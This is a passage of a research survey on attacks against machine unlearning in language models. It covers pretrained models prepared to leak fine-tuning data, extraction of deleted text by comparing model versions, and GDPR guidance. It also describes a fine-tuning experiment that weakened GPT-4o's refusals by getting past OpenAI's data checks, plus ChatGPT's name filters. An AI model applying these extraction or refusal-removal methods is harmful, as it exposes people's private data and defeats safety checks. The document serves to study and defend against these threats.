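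The table compares an untouched model with a prepared one after the same fine-tuning. The attacker scores each sequence by how much its loss differs between the original pretrained model and the fine-tuned one. AUC is the chance, in percent, that a random training record scores higher than a random record from outside the training set, so random guessing gives 50. QLoRA applies LoRA to a compressed model.

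| | News, AUC | Personal data, AUC | Personal data, records found at 1% false alarms | Personal data, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2, full fine-tuning | 81.0 → 88.4 | 84.8 → 95.7 | 19.2% → 61.6% | 9.15 → 11.03 |
| GPT-Neo, full fine-tuning | 80.7 → 86.4 | 90.6 → 94.9 | 24.2% → 51.0% | 19.68 → 19.74 |
| Llama2, LoRA | 74.6 → 81.1 | 69.2 → 75.8 | 7.4% → 10.6% | 9.14 → 9.13 |
| Llama2, QLoRA | 74.7 → 80.1 | 69.0 → 75.8 | 6.0% → 9.6% | 9.07 → 9.28 |

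With about five false alarms, the attacker identified 308 of the 500 training records in the worst case, compared with 96 for the untouched model. Training records would probably make up a much smaller share of a real list of candidates. If only 100 of 100,000 candidates were in the training data, the same attack would find about 62 of them and raise roughly 1,000 false alarms.

Rashid and colleagues call the change in perplexity negligible, which is true of most of their results. But with full fine-tuning of Llama2 on the personal data, perplexity rose by about 20%. A victim could notice this increase only by fine-tuning a clean copy of the model for comparison.

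### Data extraction

In the extraction attack, the attacker knows the first 20% of each record. Before publishing the pretrained model, the attacker adds a false ending to each opening and runs GA on the resulting text. The table shows how many of 500 records the model completed correctly after fine-tuning, again starting from either an untouched model or a prepared one.

| | News | Personal data |
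|---|---|---|
| Llama2, full fine-tuning | 93 → 177 | 8 → 32 |
| GPT-Neo, full fine-tuning | 79 → 120 | 42 → 103 |
| Llama2, LoRA | 6 → 18 | 0 → 5 |
| Llama2, QLoRA | 5 → 17 | 0 → 0 |

These figures are for false endings that the pretrained model wrote itself. Endings made of random words helped less, raising the first result only to 124. A likely reason is that the model would otherwise give its own endings in place of the private text, so GA removes the main alternatives.

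Repetition in the private data made extraction much easier. The prepared Llama2 completed 402 of 500 personal records when each appeared ten times, and 32 when each appeared once. Rashid and colleagues give no matching figures for a model without this preparation, so it is unclear how much of the increase the preparation caused. Removing duplicates before fine-tuning would be a sensible precaution either way.

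LoRA also gave considerable protection with little loss of performance. An untouched Llama2 had almost the same perplexity on the personal data with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, and on the news abstracts its perplexity was only about one point higher with LoRA.

### What the attacker must know in advance

The attacker has to choose the target records before publishing the model. Membership inference requires the full text of every candidate record and a service that reveals the model's loss on a given text. Extraction requires only the opening of each record and the model's generated text. Neither attack requires access to the victim's weights, control over the private data or knowledge of the fine-tuning method.

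These requirements make the attack suited to someone who already has a particular victim in mind, such as a person who knows the names of a clinic's patients and the standard format of its files. It is a poor way to collect unknown secrets from strangers. The victim also has to choose the attacker's model from among many.

Suppliers can also prepare a leaking model without unlearning. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) lowered the model's loss on the target records instead of raising it on noisy copies. When Rashid and colleagues imitated this method on Llama2 and the news abstracts, its AUC was 76.6, below the 81.0 they got with an untouched model. That result covers one setting and comes from researchers with a rival method, and Wen and colleagues report much higher leakage across a range of models. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes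 a more general threat, in which an attacker can later extract nearly all the queries in the victim's fine-tuning data from a backdoored open model under ideal conditions.

### Differential privacy as a defense

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the trained model, usually by capping each record's gradient and adding noise. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means a stricter limit. Rashid and colleagues tested two settings but did not name the model or dataset.

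| | No protection | $\varepsilon = 50$ | $\varepsilon = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership AUC, untouched model | 68.2 | 51.6 | 50.6 |
| Membership AUC, prepared model | 86.2 | 64.0 | 61.2 |
| Records extracted, untouched model | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Records extracted, prepared model | 19 | 5 | 4 |
| Perplexity, untouched model | 67.5 | 96.8 | 101.1 |

The defense stopped most of the extraction and weakened membership inference, but raised perplexity by 43% to 50%. The membership rows make the preparation look more effective than it was, because the attacker used plain loss on the untouched model and the stronger relative score on the prepared one.

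Both settings are also loose. Ignoring a small extra allowance in the definition, $\varepsilon = 10$ lets one record change the probability of an outcome by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The protection in the table therefore comes from the noise's effect on this particular attack, not from a strong guarantee. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in another paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, tampered with a model's weights so that they captured individual fine-tuning records, and concluded that loose settings are unsafe when the victim cannot trust the pretrained model.

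### Leaks from comparing a model before and after deletion

A deletion made in good faith can also leak data. The original and unlearned models differ mainly because of the forget set, so anyone who can query both may be able to work out what the set contained. If the weights are published, an outsider only has to keep a copy of the original model. If the model is offered through a commercial service, the outsider would need to have saved the original's token probabilities before the update.

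*Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) introduced attacks on image classifiers that compare the model before and after unlearning. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) applied the same comparison to language models to identify deleted texts and, with access to the weights, to reconstruct them.

Better unlearning does not remove the problem. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, extracted text after exact unlearning, meaning that they fine-tuned the pretrained model again from the start without the forget set. Their attacker knows the first part of each deleted text and scores each possible next token by

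$$\log q = \log p_{\text{after}} + w\,(\log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}}),$$

where $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are the token's probabilities in the two models and $w$ is greater than 1. Suppose that the text says Montenegro went to school in Seville. The original model gives "Madrid" a probability of 0.40 and "Seville" 0.30, and the retrained one gives them 0.45 and 0.05. With $w = 2$, the score is the logarithm of $p_{\text{before}}^2/p_{\text{after}}$. This ratio is 0.36 for "Madrid" and 1.8 for "Seville", so the attacker recovers a fact that the original model alone would have got wrong. A filter removes tokens that the original model considered extremely unlikely, since their ratios are mostly noise.

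The table shows the percentage of deleted texts whose remainder the attacker recovered exactly. For the patient records, which are synthetic, the attacker knows details such as a name, birth date or visit date.

| | Retrained model alone | Original model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| News articles, Llama2-7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| TOFU authors, Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
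| TOFU authors, Llama2-7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Biology papers, Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| Biology papers, Llama2-7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Patient records | 0.0 | 14.0 | 21.0 |

The deletion protected the patient records from anyone who had only the new model. Someone who had also kept the old model could already extract 14 of the 100 deleted records, and the deletion exposed another seven.

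Wu and colleagues tried to obscure the comparison by adding unrelated text to the retraining data, but even ten times as much unrelated text as deleted text reduced extraction only slightly. Adding noise to the training updates worked better, but the amount needed to remove most of the attacker's advantage also erased nearly all of the model's gains from fine-tuning.

### Whether approximate unlearning leaks more

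Wu and colleagues found smaller gains after approximate unlearning. On TOFU with Phi-1.5, using both models together produced 7.3% exact matches after GA and 8.0% after negative preference optimization (NPO), compared with 12.0% after exact unlearning. GA had damaged the unlearned model so badly that its difference from the original no longer indicated which text had been deleted.

*TRACE* (2026) came to the opposite conclusion with a different attack, which needs no part of the deleted text. The attacker has the weights of the original and unlearned models and first compares their embedding tables, which store one vector for each token. In these experiments, a token's vector changed only if the token appeared in the text used for unlearning, so the changed vectors give a short list of candidate words. The attacker then assembles sentences from the list and keeps those that are likely under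 the original model but much less likely under the unlearned one.

When Llama2-7B had unlearned eight TOFU samples, this attack reconstructed 95.0% of them word for word after GA and 93.8% after NPO. With 128 samples, it reconstructed more than 70%. It was far less effective after exact retraining, although it could still recover a few texts.

The two results probably differ because the attacks use different evidence. Wu and colleagues treat the difference between the models as if it came from ordinary training on the deleted text, an assumption that fits exact unlearning but fits GA poorly. *TRACE* looks for text that has become abnormally unlikely, which is an effect GA produces. Memorization also matters, since on a smaller model, TinyLlama, the share of exact reconstructions rose from 51% to 84% as the original fine-tuning went from four passes to six.

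Without access to the weights, the TRACE attacker has no list of candidate words and must search the whole vocabulary using token probabilities. On TinyLlama with five passes, this lowered exact reconstructions from 76% to 55%. Adding noise during unlearning reduced the reconstructions' ROUGE-L score from 0.88 to 0.41, but the model also forgot less. A provider might remove the candidate list with less of a tradeoff by keeping the embedding table fixed during unlearning, though the attacker could still use the probabilities.

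### Leaks from the unlearned model alone

Some attackers do not need the old model. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) studied models that refuse questions about deleted material. If a medical assistant answers ordinary questions about a patient but refuses one about HIV treatment, the refusal suggests what the provider removed.

The attacker starts with questions known not to be in the forget set, turns them into templates and tries different names in each. After every answer, it updates its estimate of which names and templates lead to unusual refusals, and uses more queries on the most likely ones. In tests on three models with seven or eight billion parameters, the attack always identified the deleted subject and reconstructed up to 95% of the deleted questions. It assumes that the subject also appears in the retained questions.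 The attack would reveal much less about a model that guessed plausibly, as a retrained one might.

The same difficulty affects proof of deletion. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) points out that a difference large enough to prove that text is gone can also reveal that it was once there. Providers could show such evidence to an auditor without giving it to users.

Deleting some training data can also expose the rest. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, retrained an image classifier after a deletion and found that a standard attack recognized 90.9% of the retained CIFAR-10 images as training data, up from 80.3%. The experiment did not involve a malicious request, and the figures may not apply to language models.

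### Privacy benchmarks

PrivLeak is a common privacy score for unlearned language models. *Less is More* (2026) describes it as a measure of how well an attacker can separate the forget set from unseen text, relative to a model retrained without the forget set. The ideal score is zero, which a retrained model gets by definition. But Wu and colleagues extracted deleted text by comparing a retrained model with its predecessor, so a good PrivLeak score does not show that a model is safe from an attacker who kept the old version.

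*Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrivUB, a broader benchmark of 21 attacks and defenses. It covers membership inference, reconstruction of deleted data and recovery of forgotten knowledge. Comparing two versions of a model consistently revealed more than querying the original alone, and membership attacks designed for image classifiers also worked on GPT-Neo. The defenses gave limited protection. One made NPO more resistant to retraining on deleted biology text, but this protection weakened as the attacker used more samples.

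Despite the benchmark's title, many of its before-and-after results come from image classifiers, including all the reconstruction scores in its main comparison. The language-model tests mostly cover recovery of forgotten knowledge through further training, compression or altered prompts.

### A model prepared to leak when someone deletes data

An attacker could in theory combine the two threats by publishing a pretrained model that leaks private data only when the victim later deletes some of it. As of December 2026, no one appears to have demonstrated this. In the attack by Rashid and colleagues, fine-tuning causes the leak and the victim never runs unlearning. The studies that compare models before and after unlearning start from untampered models. The benchmark by Qian and colleagues has no category for the combination, and Fu and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who interfere with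 the unlearning process. Released models with hidden recall also differ from the combined attack, because their supplier controls the unlearning run.

The combination might work, because a prepared model memorizes its fine-tuning data more strongly, and stronger memorization made reconstruction easier in the TRACE experiments. But Wu and colleagues found that having both the original and the unlearned model helped less as the original memorized more, because an attacker could then extract most of the text from the original alone. Preparing the model might therefore increase the total leak but reduce the part that deletion adds. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to fine-tune a prepared model and an untouched one on the same records, delete the same records from both, and measure the leak before and after each deletion.

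## Evidence from commercial services

Most of the attack tests used models that researchers could retrain however they liked. A commercial provider runs its own checks, and may not use unlearning at all when someone asks it to remove personal data.

### A test on OpenAI's fine-tuning service

Song and colleagues tried to weaken GPT-4o's refusals through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The service offered only supervised training and direct preference optimization (DPO), so they ran DPO with refusals as the rejected answers. They also imitated negative preference optimization (NPO) by using random strings as the preferred answers. They reasoned that training would hardly change the probability of a random string, so it would mostly make refusals less likely.

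On HEx-PHI's 300 harmful instructions, the share of unsafe replies rose from 7.7% to 17.0% with DPO and to 16.7% with the imitation of NPO. Each increase amounts to about 28 replies, too many to attribute to chance. But the same two methods had raised the share to between 61% and 77% in the small open models.

Song and colleagues attribute most of this gap to OpenAI's safeguards. The company checks the training data, tests the finished model, and screens its replies during use. The refusals passed the first two checks even when undisguised, so the researchers think the third blocked many unsafe replies. OpenAI also let them adjust only the number of passes over the data, the learning rate within limits, and DPO's $\beta$, which made the attack harder to tune.

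They could not test either explanation separately, and differences between the models may also matter.

OpenAI's data check stopped three older attacks, which train a model on harmful answers, a changed identity, or preference pairs with reversed labels. Harmless training data passed the check and barely changed the model's safety. A check for harmful text is unlikely to reject a polite refusal.

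Song and colleagues' own classifier caught every undisguised GPT-4o refusal and at least 97.7% of each disguised kind. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's disguised refusals were easier to detect than Llama's because GPT-4o's original refusals are simpler and less varied. For the undisguised refusals and those disguised as personal data, fewer texts remained than the ten OpenAI requires for a training run. The other two kinds raised the share of unsafe replies to only 8.7%, or about three more replies in 300, which could be chance. The researchers sent their methods and GPT-4o results to OpenAI, but the paper mentions no reply.

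This experiment used a customer fine-tuning service as a stand-in for unlearning, so it does not show that anyone can weaken ChatGPT through a removal request. A fine-tuning customer writes the training examples, chooses a training method and receives a separate version of the model. Someone who asks OpenAI to remove personal data controls neither the examples nor the method. However, if such a request did lead to unlearning on the shared model, any damage would affect every user.

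### What European regulators expect

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over the data used to train a model, and over the model itself unless it is anonymous. CNIL, the French regulator, explains in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that large language models trained on public sources are generally not anonymous, because they can output information about people.

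The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, reiterates in *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) that people have a right to object whenever a company relies on "legitimate interest" as its legal basis for processing their data. OpenAI relies on this basis for personal data in its training material, according to its *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*. After a valid objection, a company has to stop processing the data unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests.

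CNIL does not require providers to use unlearning. It names retraining and output filters as practical responses, but considers retraining expensive and delicate, and filters imperfect. What a provider must do depends on how sensitive the data is, how much harm its disclosure could cause and how much the remedy would cost. A false criminal accusation in a model's output therefore calls for more effort than a public official's job title.

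According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, a provider can retrain periodically to handle many requests at once. Where retraining would be disproportionate, the provider should use robust filters. CNIL prefers general rules that stop a model from producing personal data, rather than "blacklists" of the people who complained.

Cost can limit what a provider must do to remedy a problem, but it doesn't excuse the provider from acting. The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* reports that an EDPB taskforce on ChatGPT told OpenAI that technical impossibility does not justify breaking the law. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* reports that the taskforce also observed that OpenAI steers people from correction toward erasure when correction is not technically feasible.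 Erasure is easier to imitate with a filter because the service only has to withhold an answer, whereas correcting a false birth date requires it to give the right one.

CNIL also suggests a check that would make some malicious requests harder to make. A developer can ask the person for prompts that seem to reveal memorized data, then query the model. The developer still has to rule out a lucky guess or a web search as the source of the answer. But if the model never produces the information, there may be nothing to remove.

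CNIL limits its position to the current state of the art. If unlearning becomes more reliable, regulators could start to expect it, and outsiders' requests would then lead to changes in model weights more often.

### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google handle requests

Before training, OpenAI excludes sites that collect personal information and removes duplicates from its data. It then runs a tool that masks remaining personal details, as described in OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence*. It also trains its models to decline requests for private information. These steps apply to everyone, whether or not they request it.

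OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains how individuals can ask the company, after a model has been trained, to stop certain personal information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. Anyone can apply, with or without an account. Applicants fill in a form with the personal details, links to chats that contain them, reasons for removal and proof of identity. OpenAI's staff then weigh privacy against free expression and the public interest.

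OpenAI does not say how it carries out removals. It probably blocks at least some information at the output, because ChatGPT can also find information through a web search, and changing the model's weights would not stop it from repeating what it found. OpenAI's decisions on inaccurate answers also depend partly on "the technical capabilities of our models", according to its *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026.

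Anthropic asks for similar evidence, such as the prompt, a screenshot of the answer or relevant web addresses. It says it has limited ability to find one person's information in its training data. Its *Model training notice* says Anthropic will make a reasonable effort to correct false personal information, but that this may not always be possible. Where the GDPR applies, Anthropic responds within a month, or up to three months for complex or repeated requests. That is little time to train a new frontier model, so a company that wanted to meet the deadline would probably need to use a filter first.

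Google accepts objections and correction requests about Gemini's answers through its help center or a menu below each answer, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. The notice does not specify the technical method for handling these requests.

None of the three companies says in these documents whether it has ever changed a released model's weights because of one person's request. They also do not say what text they would use for such an update, or whether they would then test for damage to other subjects. Song and colleagues likewise found little transparency about how providers handle unlearning requests in practice.

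The application rules make some attacks harder. OpenAI requires proof of identity, and both OpenAI and Anthropic may ask a representative for evidence of authority, so an attacker could not easily submit a long list of other people's names. Senders still have some influence through the chat links, prompts and web addresses they provide if the company uses them to build a forget set, but neither company's instructions include an option to upload text for training.

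OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot independently investigate disputed facts, so someone might still mislead its reviewers into hiding true information. This simpler abuse would harm the public, but it is not collateral forgetting, because only the information specified in the request disappears.

### Names that ChatGPT would not produce

Around the start of December 2024, users found that certain names made ChatGPT stop responding. Willison (2024) listed the names in *3rd December 2024*, a blog entry about an article by the journalist Benj Edwards: David Mayer, Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Many of these people had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. Hood, an Australian mayor, had settled with OpenAI out of court after ChatGPT invented claims about him.

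According to 404 Media's *Not Just ‘David Mayer’*, three of these names each triggered an error message and ended the chat when typed anywhere in a prompt. The same happened when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. A filter that only searched the prompt for the name would have missed that request, so the service probably also checked the model's output.

The blocks affected only the consumer ChatGPT apps. Willison noted that developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface could still get responses containing the names. This is strong evidence that OpenAI had put a filter around the model instead of removing the names from its weights. The complaints suggest why OpenAI blocked several of the names, but nobody could tell which David Mayer the block concerned.

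Blocking a name affects everyone who shares it. *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, Kowatek's repost of Edwards's article, gives the example of a teacher with a student called David Mayer. ChatGPT would refuse to sort the class list because of a block aimed at someone else, although the student had never asked OpenAI for anything. The block leaves the model itself unchanged, so it is not a form of forgetting.

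Edwards pointed out that the filter also let outsiders stop ChatGPT from processing a web page by adding a blocked name to it. Zoeller (2024), in *The Curious Case of David Mayer, the man ChatGPT cannot name*, warned that people could weaponize such blocks. An attacker would only need to know a name already on the list, and would not have to file a forget request. Neither article appears to document a real attack of this kind.

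The error messages also harmed privacy because they drew attention to the blocked names and led people to look for the complaints behind them. A vague answer would have revealed less than a chat that suddenly stopped.

OpenAI soon removed the block on "David Mayer", but other names continued to trigger errors, as The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported. A provider can delete one entry from a filter without changing the rest of the service. Undoing one unlearning run is harder if the provider has since trained the same model on other requests. Filters can also be more precise than these were. For example, a rule could block a false criminal accusation about Brian Hood but allow his name on a list of mayors.

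### Which attacks depend on the provider's method

The table compares two alternatives to approximate unlearning. The provider can filter answers and leave the weights unchanged, or delete the data and train a new model. The entries follow from how the attacks work, and researchers have tested only some of the attacks under retraining.

| Attack | What the outsider needs | With output filtering only | With full retraining |
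|---|---|---|---|
| Common words planted in the forget set | To write text for the forget set | Fails | Fails |
| Refusals disguised as data to remove | To write text for the forget set | Fails | Fails if the safety-training data stays in place |
| Proxy requests | To name permitted subjects | Fails | Should fail |
| Deletion of chosen training examples | To select genuine training examples | Fails | Can still lower accuracy |
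| Deletion of data that masks a backdoor | To contribute poisoned data and request deletion | Fails | Can work |
| Comparison of models before and after deletion | To query both versions | Fails, but a visible block can reveal its subject | Can work |

The first two attacks work only if the provider updates the model on text that the outsider wrote. A provider that accepts only names therefore avoids them, but is still vulnerable to proxy requests. Output filtering stops all three attacks because requests then don't change the model's weights.

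Filtering leaves the information inside the model, where a new prompt or a product without the filter may still reveal it. It also does not protect models with published weights, because people who download them can run them without any filter. To remove knowledge from such a model, a developer has to publish new weights and persuade users to switch. CNIL's recommendations allow providers to require the switch by contract, according to PPC Land.

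Private services may also be more exposed than ChatGPT. Song and colleagues consider it plausible that a company running a model for its own staff would accept every unlearning request, because it trusts its users. A malicious employee could then supply the forget text directly.

Output filtering for removal requests does not protect against a supplier who has already tampered with the model, so the company that adopts the model needs a separate defense.

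### Whether a malicious request has damaged a deployed model

The attacks on language models described in the preceding sections were all experiments, and none of those studies documents a malicious forget request that damaged a language model in public use. The blocked names in ChatGPT are not an example of one, because there is no evidence that any of the people concerned meant to harm other users, and the filter did not damage the model.

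The lack of a documented case does not show that such attacks fail. If providers only filter outputs, attackers have had no unlearning run to exploit, so the models' resistance has never been tested in practice. If some providers do change weights, outsiders would struggle to notice the damage, because a chatbot that gives wrong answers about one obscure subject looks much like any other chatbot that makes mistakes, and companies often replace their models for unrelated reasons.

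Nobody can estimate from public evidence how often attackers use forget requests against commercial models. To confirm an attack, investigators would need the original request, proof that the provider changed the weights because of it, and tests of the model on the affected subject from before and after the change. Only the provider is likely to have all three.
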